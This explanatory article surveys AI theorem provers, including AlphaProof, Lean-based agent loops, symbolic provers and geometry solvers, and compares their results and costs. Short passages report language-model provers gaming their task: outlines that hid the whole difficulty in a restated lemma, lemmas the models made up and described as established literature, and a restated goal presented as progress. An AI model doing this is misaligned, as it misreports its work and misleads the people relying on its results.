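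Problem quality still matters, because a network that practises mostly on broken or trivial problems will become good at those. The scheduler helps by dropping disproved statements and rarely scheduling easy ones. The AlphaProof team also tested its translator on 50 Olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates.

In a competition, by contrast, a correct proof of the wrong statement earns no credit, so people translated the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand.

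### Training on variants of one problem

Reinforcement learning has no successful proof to learn from when every attempt at a theorem fails. For its hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore generates millions of variants of the target problem and trains on them, a method that Hubert and colleagues call *test-time reinforcement learning*.

For a claim about all real numbers, a variant might cover only whole numbers, add an assumption or use a weaker bound. Some variants will be easy enough to prove, and their proofs make the network more likely to suggest tactics that suit this kind of problem. AlphaProof can then prove harder variants, and eventually it may prove the target. It also lengthens its searches faster than in the main training. They start at 125 simulations and double after each failure, so they reach 16,000 after seven failures rather than 27.

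A variant can be false, trivial or badly chosen for the same reasons as a mistranslated problem, and the harm is just as limited. Proving a variant is only practice, and the system still has to prove the original statement. By the end, the policy and value are specialized for that one problem.

### A two-line proof of an Olympiad problem

Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) concerns four real numbers with a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1. The task is to prove that

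(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) × aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

For example, if the numbers are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first factor is 2 and the second is about 0.278, so the product is about 0.56. The second factor is the difficult one because numbers raised to their own powers don't obey simple rules of algebra.

AlphaProof's proof has two tactics. Without the routine conditions, it looks like this:

```lean
have' := Real.geom_mean_le_arith_mean4_weighted …
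nlinarith [this …, pow_three (a-b), …, pow_three (1-a)]
```

The first line brings in a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means. It takes four numbers and four weights that add up to 1. AlphaProof used a, b, c and d in both roles, which gives

aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

In the example with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the right side is 0.30, only slightly more than 0.278. It is now enough to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1, which has no variables in the exponents.

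A person could finish by writing 1 as (a + b + c + d)³ and expanding it. The terms with a² add up to a²(a + 3b + 3c + 3d). This is at least a²(a + 2b + 3c + 4d), because b is at least as large as d. Similar comparisons work for b², c² and d², and the terms left over are positive.

AlphaProof left this part to `nlinarith`, a Mathlib tactic that contains no trained model. The tactic assumes that the goal is false and multiplies pairs of known inequalities to get new ones. It then looks for non-negative multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction, such as 0 < 0. It treats every product, such as a²b, as a separate unknown, so finding the multipliers is a routine problem for standard algorithms. For instance, it might have to multiply the inequality from the first line by a + 2b + 3c + 4d, which equals (a − b) + 3(b − c) + 6(c − d) + 10d. The problem's conditions guarantee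 that each of these four terms is at least zero. The multipliers for this part of the argument would be 1, 3, 6 and 10.

The network also supplied four odd-looking hints in the second line. `pow_three (a-b)` is just the identity (a − b)³ = (a − b) × (a − b) × (a − b), which is true of any number and so adds no information. But it contains the square of a − b, and for each square it finds, `nlinarith` adds the fact that the square is non-negative. The hints probably helped by giving the tactic these extra facts to multiply. A person would more likely state directly that the squares are non-negative.

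The network therefore chose the inequality, the numbers to put into it, the tactic to finish with and the hints. `nlinarith` cannot relate aᵃ to a on its own, so it needed that inequality to be supplied. It then found the arithmetic that proves the remaining inequality, for which the network had written no argument. The kernel then had to check the result without relying on the network or `nlinarith`.

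Solutions to this problem had been public for years, and the standard one uses the same inequality. The mathematical text used in the network's early training may have included that solution, so the proof is better evidence of how AlphaProof's parts work together than of originality.

### Three of five problems in 2024

The 2024 Olympiad was a cleaner test because its problems were new. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, two in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

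Contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, while some of the system's solutions took up to three days. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all pairs of numbers that...". For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model, generated hundreds of candidate answers before AlphaProof searched for proofs, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a reader quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). The candidates included the right answer to all four problems.

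The proofs puzzled Lean experts. In the thread where Wieser announced the result (*IMO results from Google DeepMind*, 2024), Floris van Doorn pointed out that the proof of problem 2 begins with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. It then solves the whole problem in the base case, which leaves nothing to do in the induction step. The penalty on length discourages such unnecessary steps but doesn't remove them. NanoProof has a similar problem. Kripner and Straka could shorten 59% of its proofs of more than one tactic in one run by deleting unnecessary steps.

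A year after AlphaProof's 2024 results, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that an advanced version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the next Olympiad and reached the gold-medal standard. The model worked entirely in natural language, with no translation into Lean.

### What more computing time bought

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on past Olympiad and Putnam problems with four different compute budgets per problem, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one TPU, Google's own AI chip, running for one day. AlphaProof used tree search alone at the two smaller budgets and added test-time training on variants of the problem at the two larger ones.

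| Subject | 2 TPU-minutes | 12 TPU-hours | 50 TPU-days, with variants | 500 TPU-days, with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
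| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

The first two columns are the easiest to interpret because they use the same method and differ only in the amount of search. The search budget grows 360-fold, or between eight and nine doublings. Each doubling adds about one percentage point in Olympiad algebra, nearly three in number theory and about a quarter of a point in combinatorics. The extra search makes almost no difference in linear algebra.

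REAP shows a similar pattern on easier problems. When Wang and colleagues raised its search budget 16-fold, from 512 simulations to 8,192, the number of miniF2F problems it solved rose from 188 to 195. Improving the guide with reinforcement learning helped much more, raising the share solved from 62.3% to 79.9% with the same search settings. But both networks in that comparison had already learned from human proofs, so it doesn't show how a search with no trained guide would do.

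The difference between the second and third columns of AlphaProof's results is harder to interpret, because the third uses 100 times as much computing time and also adds training on variants. The table has no entry for 50 TPU-days of search with the original network, so we can't separate the two effects. As a rough estimate, if each further doubling of computing time had added as much as before, search alone would have reached about 60% in Olympiad algebra and 15% in combinatorics, less than AlphaProof achieved with variants. In number theory, it would have reached 79%, which is more. But this estimate extrapolates from only two points, and gains from extra search usually shrink, so training on variants may have helped in all three subjects.

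Some of the categories are also small. The last two figures for Putnam geometry are consistent with 6 and 7 solved problems out of 20, and the small number of problems may be why the rate drops from the second column to the third. The last two figures for Olympiad combinatorics are consistent with 13 and 15 solved problems out of 74, so increasing the compute from 50 to 500 TPU-days may have led to only two more solutions.

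As the budget grew by a factor of 360,000 across the whole table, the share of algebra problems that AlphaProof failed to solve fell by half, from 55.2% to 27.4%. In combinatorics, it fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%. The network may have been a poor guide there, but other explanations are possible. One of the Lean experts who annotated the Olympiad proofs noted in Wieser's 2024 thread that people also find combinatorics problems and their solutions very hard to formalise. A proof that takes a paragraph of ordinary prose may need many more steps in Lean, which has no tactic that helps with counting arguments quite as `nlinarith` does with inequalities. AlphaProof never found a proof for one of the two combinatorics problems at the 2024 Olympiad, even though Gemini had correctly guessed the number that the problem asked for.

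## How do today's language-model agents use the checker, and do they still need tree search?

AlphaProof's network suggests one tactic at a time, and a search tree keeps track of everything else. Most strong provers in 2026 are *agents*, programs in which a general language model works through many steps, using tools and reacting to their output. The model writes a whole proof, Lean checks it, and the model uses any errors to revise it.

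### Revising a whole proof

Even strong models write Lean poorly when they can't revise. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model 128 separate attempts at each of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and it solved none. It solved six of 30 olympiad-style problems, and still only six when it was also given a correct proof in ordinary prose, so the main obstacle was writing Lean rather than finding the argument.

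The same model did better with fewer attempts and more feedback, solving 11 of the 30 problems with a single attempt at each and up to 20 revisions. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, did not benefit from revising. It solved three of the 30 with 128 attempts and two with revisions. Kung and colleagues suggest that interpreting errors over many steps requires general abilities that specialised training doesn't supply.

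The even-number theorem shows what an error message adds. Suppose a model writes out the whole proof but makes the bad guess `use m + k`. Lean runs every line and reports that it could not prove something like this:

m * k * 2 = m * 2 + k * 2

In a tree search, this failure would only close off a branch. But the message also points to a mistake two steps earlier. The left side is twice (m * k) and the right side is twice (m + k), so the number supplied should have been m * k. The model changes that line, Lean runs the proof again, and no goals remain.

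In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple loop of this kind around general models. The model edits one Lean file, and after each edit Lean returns the errors and unproved goals. The model can also search Mathlib or test part of a proof separately. When it submits the file, a separate program, SafeVerify, checks that the theorem hasn't changed, that the proof uses only the three standard axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. If the proof fails, another call to a language model summarizes the attempt in notes, and work continues from the current file. One successful attempt went through 1,123 rounds of notes.

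Small design choices in such a loop greatly affect how many problems it solves. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while AxProverBase, an earlier loop that rewrites the entire proof after each round of feedback, solved 18. About 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations stopped at an invalid import line, an error that h1 avoids by loading all of Mathlib in advance.

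The instructions matter too. h1 uses prompts that instruct the model not to give up on a problem just because it is open, and the note-writer not to pass on any claim that a problem is too hard. On six open problems, one attempt with these instructions did better than six attempts with one-line prompts, at the same maximum cost per attempt.

The argument and the Lean proof can also come from different systems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) tells how GPT-5.2 Pro produced an informal argument in January 2026 and Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof. It was the first recognised case of an AI system solving one of Paul Erdős's open problems autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. (Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, was famous for posing problems, and an online catalogue lists more than 1,200 of them.)

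### Outlines with gaps

A long proof is hard to write in one go, so agents often start with an outline. The model states the main lemmas, puts `sorry` in place of their proofs, and proves the theorem from them. Lean can then check that the theorem follows from the lemmas before any of them has been proved. The remaining work is to prove the lemmas, which are smaller problems.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this with Erdős problem 125, open since 1996. Let A be the set of whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and let B be the same for base 4. The question is whether the sums of a number from A and a number from B have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the whole numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level for all large N. The paper's system, AlphaProof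 Nexus, proved that they don't.

The proof uses the fact that powers of 3 sometimes come close to powers of 4. For example, 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in A below 243 is 121, and the largest number in B below 256 is 85. Their sum is 206. Any larger sum must use a number of at least 243, so no sum falls in the range from 207 to 242. One such gap isn't enough, so the proof uses near-coincidences at larger and larger scales to thin out the sums repeatedly.

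In the episode that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the model first guessed that the answer was no and wrote an outline. It then sent the gaps to AlphaProof, which in ten minutes proved the bounds on the sizes of the sets but not the main lemma. The model decided this lemma was too big and split it up. One new lemma stated that suitable powers of 3 and 4 exist, and another that the sums have a gap at those scales. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

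Lean can check that an outline is valid, but not that it makes the problem easier. When Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the most promising outlines for problems their agent had failed to solve, they often found that one gap contained the whole difficulty, as a lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. Other outlines relied on lemmas that the model had made up but described as established results in the literature. The proofs of these lemmas were still missing, so Lean never accepted the theorems that depended on them.

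LEAP uses a second language-model call to review each outline before working on it. Without this reviewer, LEAP failed in all eight attempts at problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam. In one attempt, it unfolded the definitions in a statement to get a new lemma, then folded them back and presented the original statement as the next thing to prove. With the reviewer, it solved the problem within two attempts.

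LEAP also stores all its lemmas in a shared graph, so a lemma proved for one outline is available to the others. When Kung and colleagues removed the sharing, LEAP solved 22 problems instead of 25 on the basic set of 30, and 12 instead of 17 on a harder set of 30.

### AlphaProof Nexus

The full version of AlphaProof Nexus searches over outlines. Ten copies of a prover based on Gemini 3.1 Pro work in parallel, each picking an outline from a shared collection, improving it and putting the result back. They can send gaps in the outlines to AlphaProof, which runs up to about 400 simulations on each gap and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure.

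The search needs some way to tell which unfinished outlines are promising, and Lean can't provide one. A cheaper model therefore compares outlines seven at a time for clarity, plausibility and novelty. The rankings produce an Elo rating for each outline, as in chess. The provers choose among the 64 best by this score:

score = rating + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (visits to this outline + 1)

The rating is scaled to between 0 and 1. After 400 total visits, the bonus is 4 for an outline that no prover has tried and 0.2 for one that provers have picked 19 times. A new outline that makes the top 64 is therefore picked quickly. AlphaProof uses a very similar rule to choose tactics, so Nexus in effect searches over plans instead of single steps.

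Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 Erdős problems that already had formal statements, and it solved nine. Two of the nine are parts of a question from 1970. Two others are variants of catalogued problems, one of which Erdős did not pose. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the cost of attempting the 344 problems the agent failed to solve. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

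The team then tried simpler versions of the agent on the nine solved problems. The most basic, a loop of writing, checking and revising without AlphaProof or shared outlines, solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than this loop on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the others in the comparison. AlphaProof alone solved none of the nine, and the basic loop with smaller Gemini models also solved none.

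The basic loop's success surprised the team, which had chosen the elaborate design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when the project began. The test probably understates how well the basic loop did, because it used only problems the full agent had already solved and gave the basic loop no chance to solve any that the full agent had missed.

### Simpler loops, newer models

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with Nexus directly, using the same Gemini model on five of the nine Erdős problems.

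| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Nexus basic loop, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Nexus full agent | 76% | $317 |

The full agent's success rate is based on only ten attempts per problem, so its shortfall could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since including failed attempts raises h1's cost only to $138.

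In *OEIS OPEN*, Adamczewski (2026) gave a simple agent the same 492 OEIS conjectures that Nexus had attempted, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them, more than three times as many as Nexus. On a random subset of 100, adding helper agents or an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

This comparison is weaker evidence about search than it appears from the raw numbers, because Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model in Nexus. The mathematicians who ran Nexus also checked by hand that the formal statements of its 44 results were right, whereas Adamczewski took the statements as they were. A second checking program rejected proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect and accepted two others whose checks had run out of resources the first time, bringing the total to 144.

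The reported cost of about $10 per solved conjecture also excludes failed attempts. If every failed attempt used its full $50, the cost per solved conjecture would be closer to $130.

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a much less expensive system, a public proving service that runs an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with no extra training. The model tries out steps in a live Lean session before writing them into the proof file. If a run fails, a new one starts from the saved work. On PutnamBench, a collection of 672 past Putnam problems, the system proved 86% on the first attempt and all but two after restarts. At list prices, the whole benchmark would have cost about $113.

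REAP, by contrast, uses tactic-by-tactic tree search with a network of only 1.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report that it solved 21 of 660 PutnamBench problems.

| System | Model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro and AlphaProof | 9 of 353 Erdős problems | a few hundred dollars per solution |
| h1 | GPT-5.5 | 672 of 672 on PutnamBench, with retries | $17.86 per problem |
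| OEIS Open agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 OEIS conjectures | about $10 per solution |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 12 Putnam 2025 problems | 822 minutes and about 28 million tokens in total |
| Eureka | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 670 of 672 on PutnamBench | $0.17 per problem |
| REAP | its own, 1.7 billion parameters | 195 of 244 on miniF2F | about 96 GPU-hours in total |

The systems were tested on different problems and their costs were measured differently, so the table can't be used to rank them. Solutions to most PutnamBench problems have also been public for years, and the large models may have been trained on them.

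### How much of the time goes on checking

In Eureka's successful single-agent runs, text generation took 86% of the time and Lean took 9%, so even an infinitely fast Lean would barely speed up the runs. Reasoning made up 1.3% of the tokens but 51% of the cost, because the tokens the model rereads from its earlier work are billed at a steep discount.

Tree search uses Lean far more heavily than agents do. On the 244 miniF2F problems, REAP ran about six million tactics, or nearly 25,000 per problem, and Lean rejected 65% of them. The tactics took 805 hours of running time in total. The whole test took about three hours on 800 processor cores, with 32 GPUs running the network. Eureka made about 60 tool calls per solved problem, counting searches and file edits as well as Lean checks.

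The difference reflects how much compute each guess takes. A small network can produce a tactic with little compute, so it makes sense to have Lean check thousands of them. A large model's guesses are better but take much more compute, so it makes sense for the model to read Lean's response carefully before trying again. Keeping more of this history in view helps only up to a point, though. When Moalla and colleagues varied how many steps h1 took before condensing its work into notes, it solved 50 of 100 Putnam problems with one step, 72 with ten and 60 with 200. Very long histories took little compute to reread but seemed to make the model less effective.

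### Where search still helps

Moalla and colleagues present their results as an example of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. On this view, elaborate search helps now, but stronger models will make it unnecessary.

Tree search over single tactics is clearly no longer needed for strong results, since the basic Nexus loop, h1 and Eureka all get them without it. LEAP's reviewer also looks less essential now. LEAP couldn't solve problem A5 without it, but h1 solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems with the same Gemini model and no reviewer, at about $7 each. The reviewer may mainly have fixed a weakness in how LEAP splits up problems.

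Erdős problem 125 is the best counterexample. All 16 of h1's attempts timed out in Lean, while the full Nexus agent solved it much more cheaply than the basic loop did, and LEAP solved it too. The timeouts suggest that h1's trouble was at least partly practical. Splitting a proof into separately checked lemmas keeps each check short, which may be one reason the more structured systems did well here.

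Another exception comes from FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. MerLean, a system that breaks problems down recursively, proved ten with Claude Opus 4.7, and h1 proved nine with the same model. MerLean spent $118 per theorem proved, compared with $44 for h1. With the next version of Opus, h1 proved 13, but Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that MerLean would probably have improved as well. Because this second comparison uses a different model for each system, it can't settle whether the recursive structure still helps.

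For small models, search over tactics may still be worthwhile. REAP proved 79.9% of the problems in miniF2F, while a model of the same size that writes whole proofs proved 76.6% with the same number of attempts. But each of REAP's attempts is a full tree search, so its higher score may come from using more computation. A whole-proof model with 4 billion parameters reached 86.1%.

Specialised search now looks more like a way to save money on some hard problems than a requirement for solving them, and the evidence that it saves money comes mostly from only two Erdős problems. The simple loops still search by testing steps, abandoning approaches and returning to earlier ideas, but the model, rather than a formula, controls when they do so.

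### Open problems in autumn 2026

In October 2026, Moalla and colleagues reported that h1, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had settled eight of 236 problems listed as open. One concerns the van der Waerden number W(k), the smallest n for which any colouring of the numbers from 1 to n in red or blue must contain k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9. h1 proved that W(k) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of 2ᵏ. In all eight cases, Lean's feedback guided the work and SafeVerify checked the final proof against the original statement.

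The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also came with Lean proofs, but it is less clear how much Lean helped to find them. A finished Lean proof looks the same whether error messages guided the search from the start or a model translated a complete argument afterwards.

Some of this work is also far larger than anything a single loop has attempted. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours to produce the result. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites the announcement and a public OpenAI collection of AI-written manuscripts and Lean formalisations. h1 works on one file with one agent at a time, and Moalla and colleagues leave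 open what would make a simple loop efficient at that scale.

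## On which problems does learned guessing beat systematic search?

The best learned provers solve far more competition problems than any prover that works by fixed rules alone. But in parts of geometry and algebra, systematic search does about as well, often on an ordinary computer.

The broadest comparison uses miniF2F, whose test set has 244 formal problems. Of these, 60 come from two American school competitions, 20 come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and most of the rest are exercises in algebra and number theory.

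### Provers with no trained model

`tidy`, an early Lean tactic, works through a fixed list of simpler tactics. Sledgehammer, a tool for Isabelle, sends a goal to outside automated provers along with library theorems that look relevant to it. If one of those provers succeeds, Isabelle rebuilds the proof and checks it. Tools like this are called *hammers*.

`grind`, a newer Lean tactic, keeps a growing collection of facts. Once the collection includes a = b, `grind` treats a and b as interchangeable, so f(a) = 3 gives f(b) = 3. It also splits problems into cases and has built-in procedures for arithmetic.

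Dafny is a language for proving that software is correct. It passes each statement to an *SMT solver*, a program that combines logical search with special methods for arithmetic and other common subjects. In *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025) translated miniF2F into Dafny and left every proof empty. Dafny verified 95 of the 244 test problems. One was the first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, in 1959, which amounts to showing that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 have no common factor. A person would subtract the second from the first to get 7n + 1, then subtract twice that from 14n + 3 to get 1. Dafny proved it without hints, while a learned prover's Lean proof spells out both subtractions over many lines.

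The table compares these results with those of ViaLean, a Lean prover from Xu's *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026), and those of several provers with trained models.

| Prover | Trained model? | Problems solved | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer | no | 10.4% | Isabelle |
| `tidy` | no | 18.0% | Lean, one attempt |
| `grind` | no | 32.4% | Lean, one tactic |
| Dafny | no | 38.9% | Dafny, empty proofs |
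| ViaLean | no | 50.0% | Lean, one attempt |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | yes | 50.0% | Lean, 32 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | yes | 57.6% | Lean, 32 attempts |
| Dafny with hints from Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 62.7% | Dafny, up to 4 attempts |
| REAP | yes | 79.9% | Lean, 32 tree searches |

The best current learned provers can solve almost every problem in the miniF2F benchmark. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (Nabi, Vogl and Nabi, 2026) reports that Leanstral 1.5, a general coding agent, "saturates miniF2F".

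### How ViaLean searches

ViaLean builds a graph of proof states and sorts the possible next moves into kinds, such as rewriting, proof by contradiction, splitting into cases and working backwards from the goal. It then takes one move of each kind before taking a second of any kind. Some kinds produce far more candidates than others. If there are 200 possible rewrites and one way to argue by contradiction, a single ranked list could easily rank the contradiction below many of the rewrites, whereas ViaLean takes it in the first round.

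The program also detects when two routes lead to the same state, even if the variables have different names. Suppose a proof needs ten steps that can go in any order. There are 3,628,800 orders, but only 1,024 sets of completed steps. A search that merges identical states has to explore only the 1,024, and it can reuse what it learns about a state, whichever route leads there.

Before choosing a move, ViaLean can preview the states ahead, by default up to 24 of them and no more than three steps away. It then undoes the preview. It also checks whether any known fact already proves the goal, or would prove it if a few conditions held. When a goal looks small enough, it tries Mathlib's standard tactics for algebra, arithmetic and general search. The kernel checks every finished proof.

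It isn't clear which of these features matter most. Xu describes tests that would switch them on and off under equal computing budgets, but reports no results from them. The Mathlib tactics that ViaLean calls also account for some of its success.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

ViaLean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 have the same score, but DeepSeek's model made 32 attempts at each problem. A systematic search would repeat the same steps if it restarted with the same settings, so the fair equivalent of extra attempts would be more time. ViaLean's default limit is ten seconds per theorem, but Xu notes that benchmark runs may use other settings.

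The choice of language also matters. Lean users can draw on all of Mathlib, while Bakšys and colleagues gave Dafny a library of only 174 lemmas. But they chose those lemmas by studying which facts were missing from attempted proofs, so the library should favour Dafny on this benchmark. They also supplied basic definitions that Dafny lacks. Without these definitions, Dafny still verified 142 of the 201 problems it had solved across the test set and a second set of the same size, so most of its success doesn't depend on them.

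Even provers with similar scores solve different problems. Dafny and `grind` both solved 67 of the test problems, while Dafny alone solved another 28 and `grind` alone another 12. Running both would solve 107 problems, or 44%, without a trained model.

The two methods also overlap, because learned provers routinely use systematic search. A model that writes `nlinarith` or `grind` can draw on everything those tactics do. Hints from Claude Opus 4.6, for example, raised Dafny's score from 38.9% to 62.7%. The model supplied intermediate steps, and the solver filled in the details.

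The effect of training is easier to isolate than the effect of having a model at all. Nabi and colleagues compared two general models with versions further trained on Lean proofs. The further training raised the miniF2F solve rate by 33 to 38 percentage points. Giving the models relevant theorems to read, either from Mathlib or from a map of how theorems are related, raised it by at most 3 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from practice at writing proofs, which access to relevant theorems doesn't replace.

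### Extra points in olympiad geometry

Geometry gives a sharper comparison, because researchers have tested the same system with and without its trained part. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, the predecessor of the system that worked alongside AlphaProof in 2024. Its symbolic engine applies fixed rules to a figure until it can deduce nothing new. If the theorem isn't among the results, the trained part, a language model, adds a point to the figure and the engine starts again.

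Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and we want to show that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry adds the midpoint D of BC, which isn't in the problem statement. The rest of the deduction is routine. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal, including the angles at B and C.

People had written few geometry proofs that a computer could learn from, so Trinh and colleagues made their own. They generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them and kept 100 million theorems with their proofs. About 9 million of these proofs used an extra point. The model trained on all 100 million proofs, then again on the 9 million with an extra point.

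The test set had 30 olympiad problems:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules only | 7 |
| Rules and algebra (the full symbolic engine) | 14 |
| Engine with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with extra points from hand-written rules | 18 |
| Engine with extra points from the trained model | 25 |

The hand-written rules ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computing time, so less computation doesn't explain their lower score. The trained model also didn't need a very wide search, since the system still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8 candidates at a time instead of 512.

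Two later results make the trained model look less necessary. The first used a method that the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, which gives every point coordinates and turns the theorem into equations. For example, coordinates can show that the diagonals of a parallelogram bisect each other. If three corners are at (0, 0), (a, 0) and (b, c), the fourth is at (a + b, c), and both diagonals have their midpoint at ((a + b)/2, c/2). This proof needs no extra point. In harder problems, Wu's method eliminates the unknown coordinates one at a time, and if nothing is left over, the theorem is true except perhaps for degenerate figures, such as a triangle whose corners lie on a line.

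In AlphaGeometry's original test, Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems with up to 48 hours for each. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran the method and solved 15, though they couldn't translate four of the problems. Fourteen of the 15 took less than five seconds on a laptop. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine together solved 21 problems with no trained model. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that the full AlphaGeometry had missed.

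The second result came from placing extra points without a neural network. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a new symbolic engine that solved 25 of the 30 problems when given extra points chosen at random. They then had their program, HAGeo, favor points where coincidences occur, such as three lines meeting at one point or a midpoint lying on a circle. HAGeo finds these by drawing the figure with numerical coordinates. The coincidences prove nothing, but they suggest where there may be a useful fact. With this change, it solved 28.

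A rough calculation shows why random points can do so well, and where they should stop working. Ten points in a figure determine up to 45 lines, which can cross at up to 630 new points. HAGeo adds up to six points per attempt and makes up to 4,096 attempts. If a proof needs one particular point out of the 630, random choice will almost certainly find it. If it needs two, the chance is about 27%. If it needs three, the chance is only 0.2%. (Real problems usually have more than one proof, which helps, but some useful points depend on other new points, which hurts.)

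Duan and colleagues also compared the systems on 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty:

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo | HAGeo, four times the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
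| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

This doesn't show that random points are better than AlphaGeometry's, because Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times as fast and can handle two descriptions of the same point, which AlphaGeometry's can't. The researchers also had to narrow AlphaGeometry's search to fit their time limit. Using a single engine, Trinh and colleagues solved 25 problems with the trained model and 18 with hand-written rules. A better engine seems to have made up for most of what the model contributed. HAGeo's advantage over random points is more convincing, because both used the new engine.

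Learned systems have improved too. According to Duan and colleagues, AlphaGeometry 2 solves all 30 of the original problems. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solves 84% of all olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first version. But its engine and geometric language improved along with its language models, so the gain isn't all due to better guesses.

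None of these systems relies on Lean's kernel. Hubert and colleagues used AlphaGeometry 2 for olympiad geometry because Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state many of the problems. Without the kernel's check, errors can get through. Duan and colleagues found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong because it assumed, without proof, that three points lay on a line. The faulty step was a deduction, which the symbolic engine handles rather than the language model.

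### Twenty-two million questions in algebra

In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to answer 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions. More than fifty people took part. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Equational Theories Project* how the participants answered every question by April 2025, with Lean proofs from which all the answers follow.

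The questions concern operations that combine two things into one, written x ∘ y. A *law* is an equation that holds for everything the operation applies to. For example, the commutative law is x ∘ y = y ∘ x, and the associative law is x ∘ (y ∘ z) = (x ∘ y) ∘ z. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each pair of laws, the project asked whether every operation that obeys the first must also obey the second.

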